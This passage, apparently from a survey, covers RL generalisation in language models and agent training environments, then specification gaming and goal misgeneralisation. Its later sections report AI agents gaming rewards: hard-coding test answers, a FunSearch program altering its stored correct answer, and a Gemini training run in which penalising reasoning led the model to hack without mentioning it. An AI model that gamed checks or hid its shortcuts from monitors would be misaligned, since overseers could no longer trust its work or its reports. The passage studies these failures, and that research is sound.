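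This weakens pass@k as a test, because a rise may only mean that rare successes have become more common, though a fall still shows that the model has lost something. The idea also fits the solutions they examined. Over 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new either, since one that the original model used 1% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 85% of the time.

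### From logic puzzles to hard mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, 2026) ran the most direct test of whether training on games lets a model solve mathematics problems it couldn't solve before. They trained OLMo3-7B, a fully open model, on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on 100 hard olympiad problems, giving it 32 attempts at each.

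The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so RL alone would have given it little to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate correct puzzle solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model. This raised pass@32 on the olympiad problems from 16% to 23%, and standard RL on the puzzles then raised it to 29%.

After RL, the model carried out longer chains of calculation and checking, but it proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. The researchers then ran RL again with a bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before RL. This restored much of the lost exploration, and pass@32 reached 36%.

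The result is hard to explain by better formatting or greater reliability on problems the model could already solve easily. But 7 of the 20 points came from imitating a stronger model, and 32 attempts per problem are too few to show that the newly solved problems had been impossible for the model. If the chance of solving a problem on one attempt rises from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from about 28% to 97%. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to better search and checking with mathematical knowledge the model already had.

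### Why imitation transfers less well

The same question arises when models are trained on mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by imitating correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model and the other by RL with a reward for correct final answers.

| Test | Before | Imitation | RL |
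|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation both taught the model mathematics, but imitation damaged several other skills. This is probably because RL only adjusts the probabilities of the model's own answers, which requires little change elsewhere. Imitation trains the model to write like another model, including phrases it would rarely have used.

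Huan and colleagues found evidence for this in the models' word choices. RL changed word probabilities much less than imitation did, and mainly for logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also shifted many words with little bearing on the problem. The models' internal activations fit less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, they shifted almost as much under RL as under imitation, yet the average score on those tasks was 53.2 after RL and 21.1 after imitation.

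Training models to imitate game data has had mixed results. It lowered the mathematics average in *Play to Generalize* from 47.7% to 38.0%, but it raised most of the averages in SPIRAL and helped with the olympiad problems after puzzle training. The choice of teacher may explain some of this. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the mathematics comparison with Google's Gemma 3, imitating the Qwen solutions made it worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, whereas their Qwen model improved on some. The effects of RL also differed between the two models. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same RL training raised one model's scores and lowered the other's.

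## Which training environments make language-model agents adaptable

Most of the mathematics tests in the last section needed only a written answer. AI companies also train language models as agents, which take many actions in a row, such as searching a database, reading the result and then changing a record. Environments for this kind of training are expensive to build, so developers want to know which ones teach skills that also work in unfamiliar software.

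### From the first action to the reward

An RL environment for a language-model agent has four parts: a task in ordinary language, tools the model can call, a simulated state that the tools read and change, and a checker that scores the result. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), who work at Surge AI, a company that sells such environments, describe one in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. Corecraft simulates the customer support desk of a fictional online shop for computer parts. Its state holds over 2,500 records, including customers, orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together. The model has 23 tools for searching these records or changing them, for example by processing a return.

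In one task, the model has to check whether the parts in a customer's order work together, fix any problem and work out the new price. A good attempt goes like this:

1. The model calls a tool to find the order, and the environment returns the record as text.
2. The model looks up the parts in the catalogue and finds that the motherboard doesn't fit the case.
3. It chooses a different case and calculates the new total.
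4. It writes a reply to the customer, which ends the attempt.
5. A second language model, the judge, marks the reply against a checklist written by an expert.

The reward is the fraction of checklist items that the reply satisfies. If the checklist had five items and the reply got only the total wrong, the reward would be 0.8. The task would still count as a failure in the published pass rates, because a pass requires satisfying every item.

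The model attempts each task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the shop, and training compares the rewards as it did for DeepSeek-R1. If the rewards averaged 0.5, the attempt with the wrong total would count as a good one.

### Fictional companies and copied software

In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk described a typical product, a working copy of PowerPoint sold with a rubric for grading slides. Vendors may hire management consultants or designers to write the rubric. For programming, they buy companies' code along with the record of its bugs and fixes, so a model can practise on the unfixed version. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors are selling about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI labs, some of it as RL environments.

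Some vendors invent companies for agents to train in. Turing created a pillow manufacturer, Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic. Others want records from real companies. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure has arranged nearly 100 sales of such material, for $10,000 to $100,000 per company, and that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on training environments. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock holding company for agents to practise in, argues in Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that accurate tests need the noise of real workplaces.

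Much of this spending is based on the assumption that agents learn more in realistic worlds than in simple ones. The most controlled comparisons so far use much simpler worlds than those being funded.

### One world in training, others in the test

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA is a quiz with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld is a set of household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table gives scores out of 100 for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model.

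| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

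On average, training raised scores by 41 points in the world where the model trained and by 3.4 points in the other worlds. Some of the larger gains in other worlds have a clear cause. On WebShop, the untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details, and its WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 47.07.

Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop does not, so Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. This explanation is incomplete, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. That model did get worse at ALFWorld, which also provides no list.

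Further training can also undo earlier gains. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. A model trained on all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, did well in most of them. A developer who knows where an agent will work can therefore include those environments in training. It is harder to choose environments that prepare an agent for unknown ones.

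### Rich states and long plans

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta study by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), looked for properties that predict how well a model performs outside its training environment. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The four were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

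The researchers measured the richness of a world's state by the average number of characters in its description. They measured planning by the average number of steps the starting model took over 128 attempts, each limited to 50 steps, and counted every failed attempt as 50. To score each training world, they ranked the trained models in each unfamiliar world and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better.

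| Training world | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Training in any of the four worlds mostly made the model worse in the others, and the two worlds that score fairly high on both measures did the least damage. Success in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training on Sokoban and to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like SciWorld's laboratory work than Sokoban does. Surface resemblance and realism are therefore poor guides to transfer here.

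The model trained on Sokoban still did better in other environments than the models trained on ALFWorld or WebShop after Liu and colleagues doubled its training. They extended the training to test whether the model had changed less because it had learned less. Success at Sokoban had at first risen by 35.7 points, compared with 60.6 for ALFWorld, and the longer training brought the gain to 68.4.

Four worlds are too few to establish which properties matter, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The planning measure also mostly reflects how often the starting model fails. That model solved 14.1% of Sokoban puzzles, so failures alone would account for about 43 of the 44 steps. A world with short but hard tasks would score nearly the same as one that needs long plans.

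The researchers tested richness more directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the added text could mention the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The table gives the average success rate in the three unfamiliar worlds.

| Training world | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
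|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The added text recovered nearly all of the loss from training on WebShop, but much less of the other two losses. This is good evidence that a little noise can help, much as varying the simulator helped the robot hand. It is weaker evidence about richness, because irrelevant text makes a state longer without adding anything the agent needs to understand. The study did not vary planning in the same way, since that would have changed the tasks.

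The starting model matters too. After training on ALFWorld, the WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 34.31 in the larger Qwen model but fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in the Llama model. The two studies score WebShop differently, but that doesn't obviously explain why the effects went in opposite directions. Earlier training also affected how much the Llama model forgot. This Llama model had been trained to imitate examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld before RL, and training on Sokoban then lowered its WebShop success only from 38.3% to 34.0%. In a version without that earlier training, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0%.

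### Training on realistic office work

Mehta and colleagues trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters. It went once through 1,000 Corecraft tasks, and its pass rate on 150 new tasks in the same shop rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved on tests from other developers:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (calling several tools at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
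| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The retail test is close to Corecraft's subject. Toolathlon differs more, with tasks such as grading coursework and managing servers. The model solved 19 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10, so it also became more reliable.

Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. Their experiment can't separate these from the benefit of practising any long task with tools, because they did not train a second model on a simpler or less realistic version, a comparison they leave to future work. The Sokoban result is a reason to doubt that realism is essential. Corecraft's success is compatible with the Meta findings, because Corecraft also has a detailed state and tasks with many steps.

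### More tasks or more worlds

All of Corecraft's tasks take place in the same shop with the same tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task scaling, which adds tasks under fixed rules, from environment scaling, which adds worlds with different rules. The rules determine which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. In Corecraft, a refund request from another customer would be a new task, while a version of the shop where every refund needs a manager's approval would be a new world.

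Two programs with different code may still be the same world to an agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the distance between worlds $E$ and $E'$ by what an agent could notice:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, and $D$ measures how much the probabilities of such records differ between the two worlds. The distance is the largest such difference under any policy $\pi$ in a chosen set $\Pi$. If it is zero, every policy in $\Pi$ produces records with the same probabilities in both worlds. A positive distance is less informative, because renaming every product in the shop would change what the agent observes without requiring any new skill.

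Zhang and colleagues argue that training in many worlds teaches an agent to work out new rules, as the robot hand seemed to do. Experiments by Xi and colleagues support the distinction between handling harder tasks in a familiar world and adapting to a new one. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while training it on all of WebShop raised its scores in other worlds by less than 5 points on average.

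This position paper has no experiments of its own, and Zhang and colleagues accept several limits to its argument. If an agent will always work in one stable system, more tasks in that system may be enough. Careful design by experts is often the fastest way to get a good environment, and agents may overfit to the quirks of synthetic worlds. Another difficulty is that training in a new world can teach habits that do harm elsewhere, as when performance on WebShop fell after training on BabyAI.

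### Measuring diversity by what the model learns

Developers therefore need a way to choose a useful set of training environments. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that there is still little research on measuring its diversity, complexity and realism.

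Finding a book in a library and finding a part in a warehouse may exercise the same skill, even though their subjects differ. Comparing task descriptions, a common approach, can miss this similarity. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, propose comparing the abilities that agents use and the changes that training makes to the model.

They collected 200 environments that show the agent images, and recorded 40 attempts in each by a weaker and a stronger model. GPT-5 split the attempts into small abilities, such as identifying the target position, and merged the ones that meant the same thing. This gave 72 core abilities. The researchers then built a training set by repeatedly adding the environment $e$ with the highest gain over the set $S$ chosen so far:

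$$\text{gain}(e \mid S) = \lambda_1\,\text{new abilities} - \lambda_2\,\text{redundancy} - \lambda_3\,\text{conflict}$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each term. Redundancy is high when $e$ requires nearly the same abilities as an environment already in the set. To measure conflict, the researchers compute the direction in which training on each environment would move the model's weights. Two environments conflict if their directions oppose each other, because training on one would then partly undo training on the other.

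This method chose 30 environments. The table gives scores in held-out environments for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training set | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 at random, spread across human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by the full method | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 chosen without the conflict term | 18.5 | 6.8 |

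Training on the 30 chosen environments worked better than training on all 200 or on the random set. Without the conflict term, the selection method did hardly better than random choice, so a list of abilities was not enough on its own. Each training set received the same total computing power, so a model trained on all 200 environments practised less in each one. More computing power might narrow the gap. The benefit also transferred little beyond the training environments, since scores on three general tests of reasoning about images changed by less than 2 points.

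### Learning stored in notes

All these methods store what the model learns in its weights. An agent can also write down what it learns and read it later. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested this at MIT with 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island.

The island has hills, twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and a high point called the Spire. Each agent spent 30 hours there without a task or a reward, though its instructions described it as curious and easily bored. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the conversation, so only the agent's files carried over. The agents built towers, drew patterns with cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They also ran experiments, and almost every agent found that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes.

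The researchers then gave each agent an hour to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire. The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects each, while 13 fresh copies with empty notes averaged 3.5. Both groups had the same weights, so the difference must come from the notes. The experienced agents also did better at building many five-block towers and at throwing a block onto the Spire from the ground, but not at building the tallest single tower.

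Deleting parts of the notes confirmed that the agents relied on them for specific tasks. One agent built six towers on average with its full notes, but two after the researchers erased every mention of making cubes with the rock. Its scores on the other three goals did not change. Another agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire.

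Learning by writing notes needs far less practice than training the weights. Corecraft training used 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, whereas each agent on the island gathered its notes in 30 hours. But the notes mostly describe one island, and the researchers tested the agents on new goals there without testing them on a second island with different rules. The ability to run an experiment and write useful notes was already in the model's weights, and agents built on weaker Claude models showed much less of this playful behaviour when they explored the island.

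Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent wrote that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers once the researchers deleted the claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it never got onto one in 30 hours of exploration or in the later tests. People can find such errors by reading the notes, but they can't simply delete the habits a model learns from BabyAI, which are spread through its weights.

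## Specification gaming and goals learned by accident

The language model that got worse at WebShop after training on BabyAI seemed to lack a skill it needed. Other systems act skilfully but do something their designers didn't want. This can happen in two ways, which need different remedies.

### Telling the two failures apart

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well by the letter of the reward or rules while defeating their purpose. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and does so by hiding things under the tables.

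Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system keeps a skill in a new situation but uses it for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose a robot learns to put mugs away in a house where the cupboard is to the left of the sink. In a new house where the bin is to the left of the sink, the robot carefully carries every mug to the bin, because it learned to take mugs to that spot rather than to the cupboard.

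Specification gaming differs from learning the wrong goal in that training rewards the unwanted behaviour itself, rather than something that happened to coincide with it. Training rewarded the tidying robot for hiding things, and the same reward would favour hiding them in any other house. The mug robot was never rewarded for throwing mugs away. It was rewarded for putting them in the cupboard, and in training, going to the left of the sink happened to put them there. In the new house, the original reward would give this robot nothing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish systems that game their reward, which score highly on it, from systems that have learned the wrong goal, which score poorly.

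A robot that drops the mugs is simply incompetent. It scores badly too, but it isn't pursuing any other goal with skill.

The designers have to change the tidying robot's reward to correct its behavior. The mug robot's reward needs no change, but the robot needs to train in houses where the cupboard isn't to the left of the sink. More practice in the same house wouldn't help, because the cupboard there is always in that spot.

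### The boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of specification gaming. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect success in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

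A simplified version shows that the agent had not made a mistake. Suppose a loop pays 10 points every 5 steps for as long as the boat keeps circling, while finishing takes 20 steps, pays 100 points and ends the game. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 for each step before a reward arrives, the two returns are

$$\text{circling} = 10\,(\gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \dots) = \frac{10\,\gamma^5}{1-\gamma^5} \approx 194$$

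$$\text{finishing} = 100\,\gamma^{20} \approx 82$$

(The noughts-and-crosses example did not discount the first move. Doing the same here would raise both figures by 1%.)

Circling is therefore the best policy, overtaking finishing after 11 loops. A better learning method would only find it more reliably. To make finishing the best policy, the designers would have to raise the prize above about 237 points. Which policy is best also depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, finishing is slightly better, by 35.8 to 34.2, but at 0.9 circling is better again, by 14.4 to 12.2. Predicting this requires knowing not just the rewards but also how far apart the targets are and how quickly they reappear.

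The targets act as a shaping reward, which pays for intermediate steps so that the agent has something to learn from before it first reaches the goal. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain that shaping can change the best policy unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, each state $s$ has a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over $n$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is

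$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing from this, and with discounting it loses a little, so circling no longer pays.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines how general the problem is. It treats a pair of rewards as hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The expected return is a weighted sum,

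$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ measures how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. A policy that chooses partly at random can shift these frequencies by small amounts. Unless the two rewards rank every policy in the same order, or one of them is constant, some shift will raise one return and lower the other. Almost any substitute for the real aim can therefore be gamed in principle. The result doesn't show that training will find the policy that does it, and it weakens when only a finite set of policies is possible, since some safe pairs of different rewards then always exist.

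### Faults in the score

Most evidence about gaming outside such simple models comes from anecdotes. In 2020, Lehman and colleagues published a collection of anecdotes from evolutionary computation, where programs improve through random variation and selection. Dharna and colleagues wrote a sequel with 26 cases, 16 of them newly reported by the researchers involved. Both groups picked cases that surprised people, so their collections show what can happen but not how often it does.

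In one case from the earlier collection, researchers wanted simulated creatures to walk quickly, so they selected for the horizontal speed of the creatures' centre of mass. The creatures instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.

Rewarding part of a task can also discourage agents from finishing it. In a StarCraft II benchmark, a team of agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Units of one alien race can regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, recalls that the agents stopped killing these units when they had the chance and instead let the shields recover, then damaged them again.

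Rewards for exploration have a similar weakness. Peter Whidden trained an agent on Pokémon Red and rewarded it for each screen that did not closely match an earlier one. The agent left the first room quickly, then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

PAIRED, the method that rewards a level designer for the gap between two agents' scores, also failed in one setting. Dennis and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot, where the designer network applied forces while the agents were moving. The designer seemed to distinguish between the agents and pushed the protagonist much harder than the antagonist, which widened the gap without producing useful lessons. The researchers did not fully work out how it told the agents apart.

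### Faults in the simulated physics

Sometimes the reward measures the right thing but the simulated world contains a loophole. In 2020, Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders, who had a head start, earned reward for staying hidden, and the seekers earned reward for finding them. In early versions the ground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

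The teams then developed the kind of play the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. But both teams also exploited flaws in the simulated physics. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game.

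The learning process treated all these discoveries alike, as ways to win. The researchers' purpose was the only reason to call blocking a doorway a success and surfing on a box a fault.

A simulator that is a neural network can have stranger faults. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which doesn't work in the real game. This was specification gaming in training, because it earned reward in the imitation, but a policy that depends on the trick will just play badly in the real game.

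Faults in the score and in the simulator can overlap. Jakob Foerster recalls early experiments on the StarCraft benchmark that used no shaping rewards. The agents' results improved, but they had learned to run out of the area where the benchmark controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The designers responded by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classed the same behaviour as a case of faulty rewards if the designers had penalised crossing the boundary instead.

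### Faults in the checker

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. But human judges can also be fooled. In a 2017 project, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Adding visual depth cues solved the problem.

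An automatic checker fails when the sign of success it tests for can appear without the task being done. In the dungeon game NetHack, one benchmark task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) guided an agent with a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, and the checker recorded success 40% of the time, far more often than for earlier agents. But the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the checker recorded a success.

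Earlier methods had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better. Earlier training can also steer an agent away from a loophole, as a Minecraft project shows. An agent trained on a broad collection of human play discovered how to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent was rewarded for the item even though it was useless, so it never learned to make the tools it needed next. A version trained only on the first minutes of human games, where players keep making basic tools, avoided this problem. The researchers think it had a stronger habit of crafting things properly.

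Evolution can produce programs that exploit a test without any planning. Lehman and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Wilke and colleagues tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test.

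Language-model agents now face automatic checkers throughout their training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents often write code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem, or exploit the test itself. They sometimes do so after noting in their reasoning that their instructions forbid it.

### Why Go is hard to game

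AlphaZero played millions of games in search of ways to win, but it didn't learn anything like the boat's circling. Even AlphaGo's strange move 37 helped it win, which was all it was meant to do.

In NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for it would learn nothing. Researchers therefore often reward the game's score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Self-play avoids this problem because agents can be rewarded for winning itself, since an equally weak opponent makes wins possible from the start.

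The other reason is that the simulated game is the real game. A Go program contains the complete rules, with no physics to approximate, and the opponent loses whatever the player gains. AlphaZero-style programs do have serious weaknesses, such as KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones, but those are failures of skill at the intended goal of winning.

AlphaZero could only make legal moves, so it had to win the game to get a win recorded. A program that can also run commands or change files lacks this protection, because it can affect the record in other ways. Some programs have won by acting on the software that runs the game instead of by playing better.

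FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, shows how much the available actions matter even when the objective is exact. A language model writes programs, another program scores the results, and the best programs become the basis for new ones. One task was to find the largest possible set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line, which a computer can check precisely. FunSearch found larger sets than anyone had before. But Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, also recalls seeing programs that attacked the scoring over time, including one that altered the stored correct answer to make it easier to match, which a search limited to lists of points could not have done.

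### The coin that moved

An exact reward doesn't prevent goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues' platform game, the coin is normally at the far right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

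By the test above, this is not specification gaming. Training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, and running right had always led it there. It never rewarded the agent for running past a coin, because reaching one always ended the level.

The score alone is a poor measure of the fault, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters. The standard agent had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than were needed to close CoinRun's generalisation gap. None of those levels separated the coin from the right-hand end, so the number of levels made no difference to what the agent learned to pursue.

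Varying the coin's position during training made the agents run past it much less often, even when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in only 2% of the levels. Randomizing a larger share of levels reduced the fault further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

Other games require more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agent improved only slowly as the region grew, and it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

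### What the agent had learned to pursue

Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour as "run right", but other descriptions might fit. For example, the agent could have been heading for the wall beside the coin. The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent also had a second network, used only in training, that estimated the value of each state. It gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference. The two networks were trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin.

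When two features always occur together in training, the reward favours neither, so the learning method's own tendencies determine which one the agent follows. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

An agent can learn a substitute goal that matches the reward imperfectly. In a game of keys and chests, each chest uses up a key and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where finding keys was the hard part. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

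It may seem generous to credit these agents with goals at all. Langosco and colleagues define the term by comparing two explanations of a record of behaviour $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the behaviour if the system pursues some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The second is its probability if the system follows some fixed rule $d$ without aiming at anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule is beforehand. If the system scores badly in the new situation and the first probability is higher on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

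In a small grid world, this calculation separated the cases well. A policy that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a route, and got stuck when it started somewhere else, had a probability of about 7%. But nobody can do this calculation for CoinRun, because there are too many possible rewards to list and weigh. For larger systems, saying that a system has learned a goal is still a judgement about which description best predicts its behaviour.

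Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous than incompetence because the system can use all its skill to reach a bad result. An incompetent agent that falls into the first pit in CoinRun never gets far toward any goal.

### A penalty on the model's reasoning

Langosco and colleagues had to move coins and open walls to find out what their agents were doing, but language models often write out their reasoning, which can make a shortcut easier to spot. MIRI cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. One possible response is to penalise such reasoning in training.

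*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case where Google did this by mistake. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

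If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run only by what the model said would have thought the penalty was working.

This was specification gaming of a faulty checker. The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but it depended on what the model wrote about them, so the model could avoid it by leaving out the admission. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The comparison used existing runs rather than a planned experiment, and the penalised run was small and not part of any released model. Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accident as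 an example of why.

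## Whether cheating learned in one environment spreads

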